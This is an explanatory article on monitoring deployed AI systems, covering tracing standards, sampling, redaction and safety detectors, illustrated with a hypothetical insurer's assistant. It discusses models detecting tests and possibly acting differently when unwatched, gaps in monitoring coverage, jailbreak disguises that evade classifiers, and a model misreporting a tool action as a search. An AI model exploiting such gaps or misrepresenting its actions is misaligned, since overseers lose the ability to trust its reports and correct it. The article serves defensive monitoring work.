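# Automated safety monitoring of deployed AI systems: tools, dashboards and reports that non-experts can understand

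## What it means to observe an AI system after release

Safety monitoring of a deployed AI system means measuring the system while people use it, to learn whether it behaves as intended and to find cases where it does not. Software does most of the monitoring. It records what the system receives and produces, flags records that look unsafe, estimates how often such cases occur, and shows the results to the operator, the person or team that runs the system and can change or stop it. Some of this information then reaches managers, regulators and the public, usually as a report or a score.

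Most of these systems are built on large language models, which generate text in response to text. Some are agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as files, code or web services. Developers were monitoring live software long before either existed. By 2008 they were settling on a set of practices called DevOps, with automated checks throughout a program's life, and a version for machine learning followed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces this history and adds that the older tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

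### Why tests before release are not enough

Models tested before release still need to be measured afterwards, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations, and *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which answers varied even under settings that should have removed the randomness. With agents, the differences add up over the steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which question-answering agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, and in which inconsistency predicted failure. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer one time in fifty, a test that runs it once will miss the problem 98% of the time, and users of a popular product may then send similar prompts thousands of times.

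Test prompts also differ from what people actually type. Developers often choose difficult or adversarial prompts because those are likely to bring out a failure. This is useful for stress-testing but a poor way to estimate how often the failure will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting misbehaviour at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The other method simulated deployment by replaying recent real conversations up to a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. It predicted the direction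 correctly 92% of the time on the comparable cases.

Better tests therefore help a good deal, but the same experiments give reasons to doubt that they will eventually make monitoring redundant. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to imperfect simulation of the tools, which engineers may be able to fix. Rare behaviour is a harder problem. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also depends on records of live use, because it starts from conversations with the previous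 model and only measurement after release can show whether its forecast was right.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, in several ways, to distinguish transcripts of test conversations from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test, but almost 100% of several traditional test sets.

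Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test, not whether they behave differently because of it. They do cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals of test awareness. A model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences, so a developer cannot simply subtract a known bias from the test result.

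Developers also cannot easily rule out that a model knows it is being tested. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that finding none does not show that the model is unaware. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the risks worth testing arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to a model, and a model could reasonably find such a task suspicious. In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits its own alignment tests, and says it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

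Rao and colleagues relay warnings that a system might behave differently when it detects monitoring, just as it might during testing. If the monitor covers every session, the model has no unwatched session in which to behave differently, but it might still hide what it does. If the monitor covers only some sessions and the model can tell which, it could behave differently in the others, which recreates the gap between testing and real use.

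### An insurer's assistant

As a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day. A session is one continuous use of the system, from the first request to the last response or action. Most sessions are general enquiries, but in some the assistant handles a claim. A session counts as unsafe if the assistant does something that could seriously harm the customer, such as giving dangerous advice about a damaged house or closing a valid claim.

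| Kind of session | Sessions a day | Unsafe sessions a day | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General enquiries | 90,000 | 18 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Claims handling | 10,000 | 32 | about 1 in 310 |
| All | 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

Claims handling makes up a tenth of the traffic and nearly two thirds of the unsafe sessions, but the operator does not know this. The servers count sessions, so the operator has the figures in the first column. Sessions don't come labelled as unsafe, however, so nobody at the company knows the true counts in the second column or the rates in the third. On average, someone would have to read two thousand randomly chosen sessions to find one that was unsafe.

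### What a server monitor misses

Suppose one of these customers has a burst pipe and sends the assistant three messages. She reports the leak, then mentions that water has reached the fuse box, then asks whether she can go into the kitchen and start mopping. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software between users and language models, describes a fault in which a proxy, the program that passes messages along, drops one of the user's messages and the model makes up an answer from the incomplete conversation. Here the proxy drops the second message, and the assistant tells the customer to go ahead. The reply is prompt and well formed. The web server returns the code 200, which means that it handled the request without error, and the monitor counts the exchange as a success.

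A conventional web monitor measures whether a reply came back and how quickly. For most of the history of web software, that was a fair proxy for whether the service worked. But an AI system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent. The share among all incidents could well be higher, since a failure that raises no error is also less likely to become public.

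Counting completed tasks instead of completed requests can still miss failures, because an agent can submit a wrong answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports on coding agents that attempted each of 50 programming tasks five times. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5, a model since superseded, submitted an answer in all five runs but never solved the task. A monitor that counted submissions would have shown a 100% completion rate on those 19 tasks.

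### Monitoring and observability

Vendors often use the terms "monitoring" and "observability" interchangeably. Monitoring is measuring a system after release to learn whether it behaves as intended. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once the system is at least partly in operation. Observability is the extent to which someone can use a system's records to work out what it did and why, including to answer questions that nobody foresaw.

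So monitoring is an activity, while observability is a property of the records. The insurer might monitor the share of claims sessions in which the assistant gives advice about electricity, because someone anticipated that risk. Observability matters when the customer with the burst pipe complains. If the insurer kept both what she sent and what the model received, an engineer can establish that her second message never reached the model. If it kept only the final reply, the engineer will see bad advice and may spend a week adjusting the model, which could not have answered correctly without that message. A company that keeps excellent records but never examines them has observability without monitoring.

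Products sold as AI observability tools differ in what they record. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), they usually keep records of each step, evaluation results, response times and the amount of text processed, but keep the actual inputs and outputs only "in some configurations". *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) groups the possible sources of evidence into five layers, from the model's internal activity to the infrastructure that carries its messages. The internal layer most faithfully shows what a model has represented, but reading it requires direct access to the model. An insurer that rents a model over the internet will usually have to rely on the other layers.

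### What there is to monitor

To help organize what to measure, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 external experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. From these, Rao and colleagues drew six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The last column below sorts the categories by their bearing on safety, which NIST does not do, using the problems that the report lists under each.

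| Category | NIST's question | Does it concern safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Yes, where a fault or a gradual decline can hurt someone |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Mostly indirectly, through outages and gaps in the records |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Partly: it includes sycophancy, the tendency to match users' beliefs over the truth |
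| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Yes: it also includes deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Partly: it includes users' breaches of the terms of service, some of them gravely harmful |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Partly: it includes harm spread so thinly over many people that no single case shows it |

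Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, as they do in the burst pipe case. The fault was in the infrastructure, an operational matter, but it appeared as a functional failure and endangered a person. If an insurer gave each category to a separate team, three teams could easily each assume the case belonged to another. The categories also reflect what practitioners and researchers discuss, which differs between the two groups. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a larger share of the literature. These shares don't measure how much harm each category accounts for.

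### Six stages, from definition to response

NIST's categories describe what to monitor, while Naveed and colleagues divide the work of monitoring into six stages. These stages apply to the insurer as follows.

1. Define. The insurer decides what counts as unsafe, which figures to track, what normal looks like and how far a figure may move before somebody has to act.
2. Observe. Software records the sessions. Recording involves no judgement: the record of the burst-pipe conversation is just one more record.
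3. Detect. A detector (any rule, statistical test, classifier or AI model that marks a record as possibly unsafe) goes through the records. Its output is a list of candidates that nobody has yet checked.
4. Notify. The candidates, or a summary of them, reach a person by way of an alert, a report or a dashboard.
5. Analyse. Someone reads the records and works out whether the alarm was right, how serious the matter is and what caused it.
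6. Respond. The system changes. Software may block a reply or retrain the model, or the operator may return to an earlier version or take claims handling away from the assistant.

For the last stage, Naveed and colleagues do not count sending an alert as a response, because the system is still doing whatever it did before. The first stage deserves as much care, since the same measurement can lead to opposite conclusions under a different baseline or threshold. If the insurer defines "unsafe" as abusive language, the monitoring will never flag the burst pipe, even if every later stage runs perfectly.

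The review found that software largely handles observing, detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the defining, analysing and responding. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, only nine had evaluated it in live production. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. A better detector would not solve this problem, because it lies in analysing and responding.

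### Who reads the results

The people at the end of this process have different decisions to make, and so need different things from the same 100,000 sessions.

Engineers deciding what to repair have little use for a count of unsafe sessions without the records behind it, because a dropped message and a badly trained model need different repairs. The operator must decide, often within hours, whether the assistant can keep running and with which functions. Separate counts for general enquiries and claims matter more for this decision than the total, because the operator could hand claims back to human staff and let the assistant keep handling general enquiries.

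Managers must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, how much to spend on reducing it and whom to inform. They will probably see one page, and a figure such as "50 in 100,000" can look reassuring or alarming depending on what is shown beside it. A regulator must decide whether the insurer is meeting its legal duties and whether to investigate or order a change. The regulator also needs to know how the insurer arrived at its figure, because an insurer that searches less thoroughly for unsafe sessions will report fewer of them.

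Members of the public must decide whether to use the assistant and how much to rely on it. The customer with the burst pipe has to choose between following the assistant's advice and calling a person. A daily average over all sessions is little help to her in judging a claim that involves water and electricity.

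## Recording what the system did

All of these readers depend on a record of what the assistant did in each session. This is usually a trace, which lists, in order, everything that happened. A trace consists of spans. Each span records one step, such as a call to the language model or a tool, with its start time, end time and details called attributes.

### From a request to a stored trace

Programs produce traces only if somebody has added code to record them, which engineers call instrumentation. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes standards and software for recording what programs do. Its *AI Agent Observability* describes two ways to add instrumentation. The makers of a framework for building agents can include it, which saves their users the set-up but can leave them with outdated recording code. Or the insurer's engineers can add a separate library, which gives them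 more control over what they record and where they send it but may not work with the version of the framework they run.

The instrumentation records only the operations its developers planned for. The database company Greptime says in its article *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* that one line of code is enough to start recording calls made through OpenAI's Python library. But the payment tool is the insurer's own program, so the insurer's engineers will probably have to write the recording code for it themselves.

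When a customer's message arrives, the instrumentation opens a root span and gives it a trace ID that every later span in the trace shares. Each later step opens a span with its own ID and the ID of its parent, the step that started it. The root has no parent, which is how software recognises it, according to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*. If a step runs on another machine, the calling program sends the trace ID and its own span ID with the request, so that the other program can label its spans to match. Engineers call this context propagation.

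As the steps finish, an exporter sends the spans to storage, often through a collector, a program that can alter or discard them first. The storage system groups the spans by trace ID and uses the parent IDs to rebuild the tree. A missing branch usually leaves no visible gap, so an engineer may not be able to tell whether a step never happened or just wasn't recorded.

OpenTelemetry uses "trace" slightly more narrowly, to mean the path of a single request. A conversation of several messages can therefore produce several OpenTelemetry traces. If the application supplies a conversation ID, it links these traces into a record of the whole session.

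### One claim as a tree of spans

Suppose that some weeks after her pipe burst, the insurer's customer asks the assistant for the £2,400 that the company has approved for her kitchen floor. The assistant looks up the claim, makes a payment and tells her that it has settled the matter. In fact it has paid her £240, and the payment tool has closed the claim. The trace has six spans:

```
invoke_agent claims-assistant           0.0 to 9.2 s
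├── chat   (model asks for the claim)   0.1 to 1.9 s
├── execute_tool look_up_claim          1.9 to 2.3 s
├── chat   (model asks for a payment)   2.3 to 4.6 s
├── execute_tool pay_claim              4.6 to 5.4 s
└── chat   (model writes the reply)     5.4 to 9.1 s
```

The layout follows OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, with a span for the agent at the top and a span below it for each model call and tool call. Different fields on these spans help answer different safety questions.

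| Field | In this session | Question it helps answer | On by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace ID | The same on all six spans | Which steps belong together? | Yes |
| Parent ID | Points to the agent's span | What started this step? | Yes |
| Start and end times | The look-up ended before the payment began | Did the agent check the claim before paying? | Yes |
| Status | No error on any span | Did a step fail technically? | Yes |
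| Model requested and model that answered | A general name and an exact version | Which model made the decision, and has it changed? | Yes, if available |
| Reason for stopping | Two tool requests, then a finished reply | Did the model finish, or did it hit a length limit? | Yes |
| Tool name | `pay_claim` | What kind of action did the agent take? | Yes |
| Agent ID | The claims assistant's ID | Which agent acted? | If the agent has one |
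| Conversation ID | The customer's conversation | What happened earlier? | If available |
| Tool arguments | £240 | What exactly did the agent do? | No |
| Tool result | £2,400 approved | What information did the agent have? | No |
| Input and output messages | A request for payment, and a reply that the claim is settled | What did the customer ask, and what did the agent tell her? | No |

The fields recorded by default show that the agent looked up a claim, paid it and replied, in a sensible order and without errors. They would reveal some failures, such as a payment with no look-up before it or two payments in a row. But they can't reveal this one, because the amounts appear only in the tool arguments, the tool result and possibly the messages. The status field doesn't help either, because by default it means that the operation finished without an error, and the payment tool carried out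 the model's call exactly.

Even a record of the messages can mislead, depending on where in the system it is made. When the same customer first reported the leak, a proxy dropped one of her three messages. If that proxy sat between the insurer's application and the model, and only the application kept a record, the input field would show all three messages the application sent, although the model received only two. The number of input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads, would be a clue. The model's provider normally reports this number, and it would be too low for three messages.

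### A shared vocabulary

Field names matter because software uses them to find data. If one program stores the model's name under `model` and another under `llm_name`, a search for `model` will miss the second program's records. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to settle this by specifying the names, meanings and formats of the fields, and which ones the recording software should fill in.

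OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the part of the specification that covers model calls and tool calls, gives each field a requirement level. The record of every model call must include the type of operation, the provider and, if available, the conversation ID. Token counts and tool names are recommended. Messages, tool arguments, tool results and the operator's standing instructions to the model are "opt-in", meaning they are recorded only if someone turns them on.

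The provider field is mandatory but can be wrong. The instrumentation fills it in with a best guess, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and some of them pass the requests on to other providers' models. An insurer should not treat the field as proof of which company processed a customer's data.

OpenTelemetry's conventions began in April 2024 with model calls. Greptime lists later additions, including agents, tools on other servers and evaluation results. An operator can use the evaluation results field to store a detector's score with the response it concerns. OpenTelemetry supplies only the field, as Wang notes, so another program has to evaluate the response.

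#### Why content is off by default

OpenTelemetry leaves out the text of prompts and responses by default, mainly because it is often sensitive and often large. Storing it can be expensive, can make privacy law apply, and can put customers' words in a system that many engineers can search. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to capture the text as long as users could turn this off. In the newer version, users have to turn it on.

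The default is to record no content. An operator can instead put the content directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or wherever the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. The third option is to keep the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, but the specification still has a "TODO" in place of instructions for recording the reference.

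An insurer that installs the instrumentation with its default settings will therefore have timings, token counts and tool names for all 100,000 sessions, and no text from any of them. This is enough to find slow tools and rising costs, but not to run a detector that reads conversations.

#### How mature the conventions are

Secondary accounts conflict on whether OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are stable. The specification marks them as "Development", the label for work that may still change, and describes a stable version as something to come. Shah's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) nevertheless reports that OpenTelemetry released a stable version in June 2026. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), the change in June was that the conventions moved from the project's main repository to one of their own, where the group responsible can revise them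 without waiting for the main release cycle. Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found the same label and no official release. Shah's sample code also uses a field name, `gen_ai.system`, that the project had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime's version history.

Renaming a field can break a monitor without anyone noticing. If the insurer's alert searches for the old name and an update starts writing the new one, the alert stops matching anything, and the dashboard may look as if the day had no problems. To reduce this risk, OpenTelemetry asks the makers of existing instrumentation to keep writing the older names until a user chooses the newer ones.

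There are also competing conventions. Villela and Nissen (2026), in a conference talk abstract, describe OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and various frameworks as solving the same problems with incompatible names. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, found that OpenLLMetry mixed newer, older and custom fields, and that OpenInference was advertised as compatible with OpenTelemetry but did not write OpenTelemetry's generative AI fields. He also describes teams that wrongly believed they were sending data in the newer format. A collector can translate between some of these formats, but an operator should probably inspect a few stored traces before relying on any product's claimed compatibility.

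### Tools for storing and reading traces

Open-source tracers include Langfuse, MLflow and the Aspire Dashboard. An insurer can run them on its own machines, which keeps customers' messages inside the company but means its staff must maintain the software. OpenTelemetry uses the Aspire Dashboard to show how a viewer can display the raw fields like a chat, with tool calls shown where they occurred, which helps anyone who has to read many records.

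Cloud services, such as LangSmith and Google Cloud Trace, store the records on the vendor's systems. The insurer has less to maintain, but another company holds whatever the traces contain. LangSmith can also take in OpenTelemetry data or send its own traces to other tools, according to *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake.

Datadog, Honeycomb and Grafana are general monitoring products that companies already use for servers and databases, so an engineer can look at a strange AI reply next to the database fault that may have caused it. Datadog accepts the OpenTelemetry fields directly, as Eom, Groves and colleagues announce in *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*.

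These groups overlap, since some products come in both self-hosted and cloud versions. None of these tools can show a step that the instrumentation did not record.

### What never reaches the trace

The insurer's assistant might ask a repair firm's server for a quote. Agents often make such requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Greptime says these requests used to produce two unconnected traces, one on the agent's side and one on the server's. OpenTelemetry's newer conventions explain how to pass the trace ID to the server, so the server's span can appear under the agent's. But both companies have to adopt the conventions, and a shared ID does not give the insurer access to the repair firm's records.

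Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify identities and pull credit histories. Even if the bank were willing to pay for complete logging, the data would be spread across companies that do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. This format would make records easier to combine once companies agreed to share them, but would not by itself give them a reason to do so.

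Operators have no record of some AI use. Many companies send their model traffic through a gateway, a single checkpoint that records every call passing through it. Wang, whose company sells one, acknowledges that a gateway cannot record calls that bypass it, or planning and tool use inside an application. If a claims handler pastes a customer's medical letter into a chatbot on a personal account, the insurer will have no record of it. The count of 100,000 sessions covers only the assistant the insurer deployed, and the company may be using considerably more AI.

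The records may also not show which agent acted. The conventions in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* include a field for an agent's unique identifier, but it is useful only if each agent has an identifier and keeps it. If the insurer runs five agents under one shared login, the payment system will record the same login for all five. An engineer who learns that one agent has been closing valid claims could not tell from the payment records which one to stop. Some customers may also send their own AI agents to negotiate, and the insurer will log those agents as people unless they identify themselves.

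Finally, many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the provider may not pass that text on. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for monitoring this reasoning for signs of unsafe plans before an agent acts. An operator can do so only if it receives the reasoning. Wang notes that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, though the conventions do include a count of the tokens it used. In the claim session, the insurer might learn that the model used 600 tokens to decide on the payment but not why it chose £240.

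### Detail against privacy and cost

Recording the missing text would help with some of these problems, but the text contains addresses, injuries, bank details and family circumstances. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* makes the operator responsible for deciding what is sensitive, because the software cannot determine this for each business.

The record also grows faster than the conversation. An agent typically sends the model the whole history with each call, so a full record of the inputs repeats the earlier text every time. In Greptime's sample trace, the first model call takes in 1,523 tokens and the next 2,841. If every call adds the same amount of text, *k*, then *n* calls produce inputs totalling *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Ten calls produce 55*k* of recorded input, although the conversation contains only 10*k* of distinct text.

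Operators can store less or restrict who can read what they store, and each way of doing so makes an investigator's work harder.

**Redaction** removes or disguises sensitive parts before storage. A collector can delete named fields, keep only those on an approved list, or replace text that matches a pattern. It can also hash an identifier, replacing it with a code computed from it, so that engineers can still see which sessions belong to the same person. OpenTelemetry warns that hashing gives weak protection when there are few possible values. If the insurer's customer numbers have eight digits, an ordinary computer could hash all 100 million of them within minutes and look up the matches. Free text is harder still to protect, because a pattern can catch a bank account number but not a sentence about a customer's divorce. Redaction can also remove evidence along with the private details,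 as Honeycomb warns its users. A rule that masked every sum of money would have made £240 and £2,400 look the same.

**Sampling** keeps only some traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that if most requests succeed quickly and without errors, an operator does not need all of them to understand the system. This works for ordinary web software, but an AI system's unsafe sessions often appear to succeed. If the insurer kept a random 10%, it would store 10,000 sessions a day, including, on average, 5 of the 50 unsafe ones. If a customer complained, there would be a 90% chance that her trace had not been kept.

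Deliberately choosing which traces to keep works better than keeping a random sample, but the timing of the choice matters. Head sampling, which decides at the start of a trace, is simple, but Honeycomb notes that it cannot select traces by errors that occur later. Tail sampling decides after more of the trace has arrived, which requires a more complex setup. Even then, a rule that kept every trace with an error would have discarded the £240 payment, because its trace contained no error.

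Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding by risk instead, with heavier monitoring where an agent can do more damage. The insurer does not know its true rates, but it could guess that sessions that move money deserve more attention. If it kept every claims session and a tenth of the general enquiries, it would store 19,000 sessions a day, including about 34 of the 50 unsafe ones. A random sample of the same size would include about nine or ten. However, problems in the less closely watched sessions become harder to find, including kinds that nobody expected there.

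**Short retention** deletes records after a set time, unless the law requires the operator to keep them longer. This limits how much a data breach can expose, but harm often takes time to discover. If the insurer deletes the text after 30 days and the customer checks her bank statement after six weeks, nobody can establish what the agent read or wrote. The insurer also couldn't run a better detector over last year's sessions to find out how long a newly discovered fault had existed. It could keep the timings and tool names longer than the text, but for this claim those fields would show only an apparently normal payment.

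**Access limits** keep the full record but restrict who can open it. Greptime notes that anyone who can open a trace can see the text stored on its spans, whereas a separate store can have its own permissions and deletion date. Access limits lose the least evidence of the four options, but they don't reduce storage costs, and they leave all the sensitive text in one place for an intruder to find. They also slow people down, since an engineer investigating at night may see that the agent called `pay_claim` but have to wait until morning for permission to see the amount. Some operators let software group the conversations and show staff only summaries, so people read less private text, but the software still needs access to all of it.

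## How software picks out unsafe behaviour

Software can look for signs of danger in stored traces or in a session that is still running, and raise an alarm, which is a mark on the session that has not been checked. Most detectors score what they read and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

| Detector | What it reads | What it produces | When it can first act | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
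| Fixed rule | Chosen fields or words | A match or no match | Before a message or tool call goes through | Almost nothing |
| Trained classifier | The text of a request, a reply or both | A probability of harm | Before or while the model writes | About a quarter of the model's own cost in one early system |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model as it works | A probability of harm | Before or while the model writes | Almost nothing |
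| AI judge | Text and a written standard | A verdict or score, often with reasons | Usually after the reply | Can equal the model's own cost |
| Drift test | Counts from many sessions | The distance between two periods | After enough sessions have accumulated | Almost nothing |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that an engineer writes in advance. Software compares a field in a record with a limit, a pattern or another field, and the same record always gives the same result. If the insurer had had a rule that blocked any payment that differed from the amount approved on the claim, it would have stopped the assistant from paying £240 instead of £2,400. A default trace contains neither amount, but a check built into the payment tool can read both without storing them.

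Such a rule fails when the engineer forgot an exception. If the insurer sometimes pays in instalments, the rule will stop those payments too. Rules work less well on language. A rule that looks for "water" and "fuse box" in the same conversation will miss a customer who writes "consumer unit", the usual British name for a modern fuse box. It will also raise an alarm on a reply that correctly tells someone to stay away from both.

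### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to list every dangerous phrase. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built classifiers to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Staff first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry (permitted) and purifying restricted chemicals (forbidden). A language model then wrote requests and replies for each category. Software varied these by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team then trained two language models as classifiers on the labelled results. One read the user's request. The other read the reply as the model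 wrote it, estimated after every token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold.

In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers running and 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Classifiers tend to miss harm that depends on context they aren't given. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checked only the reply would be given something like a recipe. Anthropic therefore tried an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request. Hired attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in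 about 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, but two cases are too few to estimate the reduction precisely.

An insurer could use the same method with a constitution about household dangers and claims. Its classifier would probably work best on the kinds of damage that the constitution covers.

### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry information about the text that the model uses to choose its next words. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the probability of harm is

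*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, engineers run the model on labelled examples and adjust *w* and *b* until the harmful ones score high and the harmless ones low.

A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

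A probe that works while the model is still writing needs careful training, because the training labels describe whole exchanges and two replies can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight to the passages that the probe scored as most harmful, so that it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens, because otherwise a single odd token could stop a harmless reply.

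Long texts cause a different error. If a probe averages its score over a whole conversation, 50 harmful tokens among 10,000 barely change the result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them within very long inputs. A linear probe that averaged everything missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of them, but raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless inputs. The team selected a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless inputs.

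Researchers disagree somewhat on how hard probes are to fool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. But in the DeepMind tests, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, while an ordinary language model asked to classify the same prompts missed 21%. The two companies tested different models and kinds of misuse, so both could be right about their own systems. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that averaging their scores worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

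An insurer that rents its model from a provider can't run a probe itself. It depends on the probes the provider installs, and a provider worried about weapons and cyberattacks has little reason to build one that detects wrongly closed insurance claims.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores another system's behaviour against a written standard. The operator can change the standard by editing a paragraph, without collecting examples or training a model, which makes judges attractive for detecting harms specific to one business. The quality of the scores depends on how the judge is set up.

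**The standard** tells the judge what counts as unsafe. The question "Is this reply safe?" leaves the judge to decide what "safe" means. A better standard for the insurer might be "Mark the reply unsafe if it tells a customer to enter a room where water may have reached electrical fittings."

**The evidence** is everything the judge receives besides the standard. In the burst-pipe conversation, the message about the fuse box never reached the model. A judge given only what the model received would find little wrong with the reply. It could detect the danger only if the insurer supplied all the messages the customer sent.

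**The score** can be a yes or no, a severity from 1 to 5, or a separate mark for each of several criteria. The operator also has to decide how to treat a missing score. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the judge returned an empty label for 5% of responses, which the researchers counted as "false". A monitor that counted missing scores as "safe" would hide any unsafe session that the judge failed to score.

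**The threshold** is the score at which the judge's mark triggers an alarm. Moving it reduces either false alarms or missed cases but increases the other, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is. For their probes, Kramár and colleagues explicitly counted a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as an equal rate of missed attacks. An insurer worried about electrocution might well give missed cases more weight than false alarms.

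#### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Only 1 in 2,000 of the insurer's sessions is unsafe, so a judge that called every session safe would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

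Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1. The judge that calls everything safe gets 0, because chance alone would produce the same 99.95% agreement.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. On a widely used set of chatbot answers, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if two verdicts were equally common. Some of the gap may arise because the percentage leaves out cases that human reviewers called a tie. Rankings also varied by test. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on these chatbot answers but twentieth on questions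 with objectively correct answers. So an insurer can't pick a judge from a general league table and assume it will be good at reading claims.

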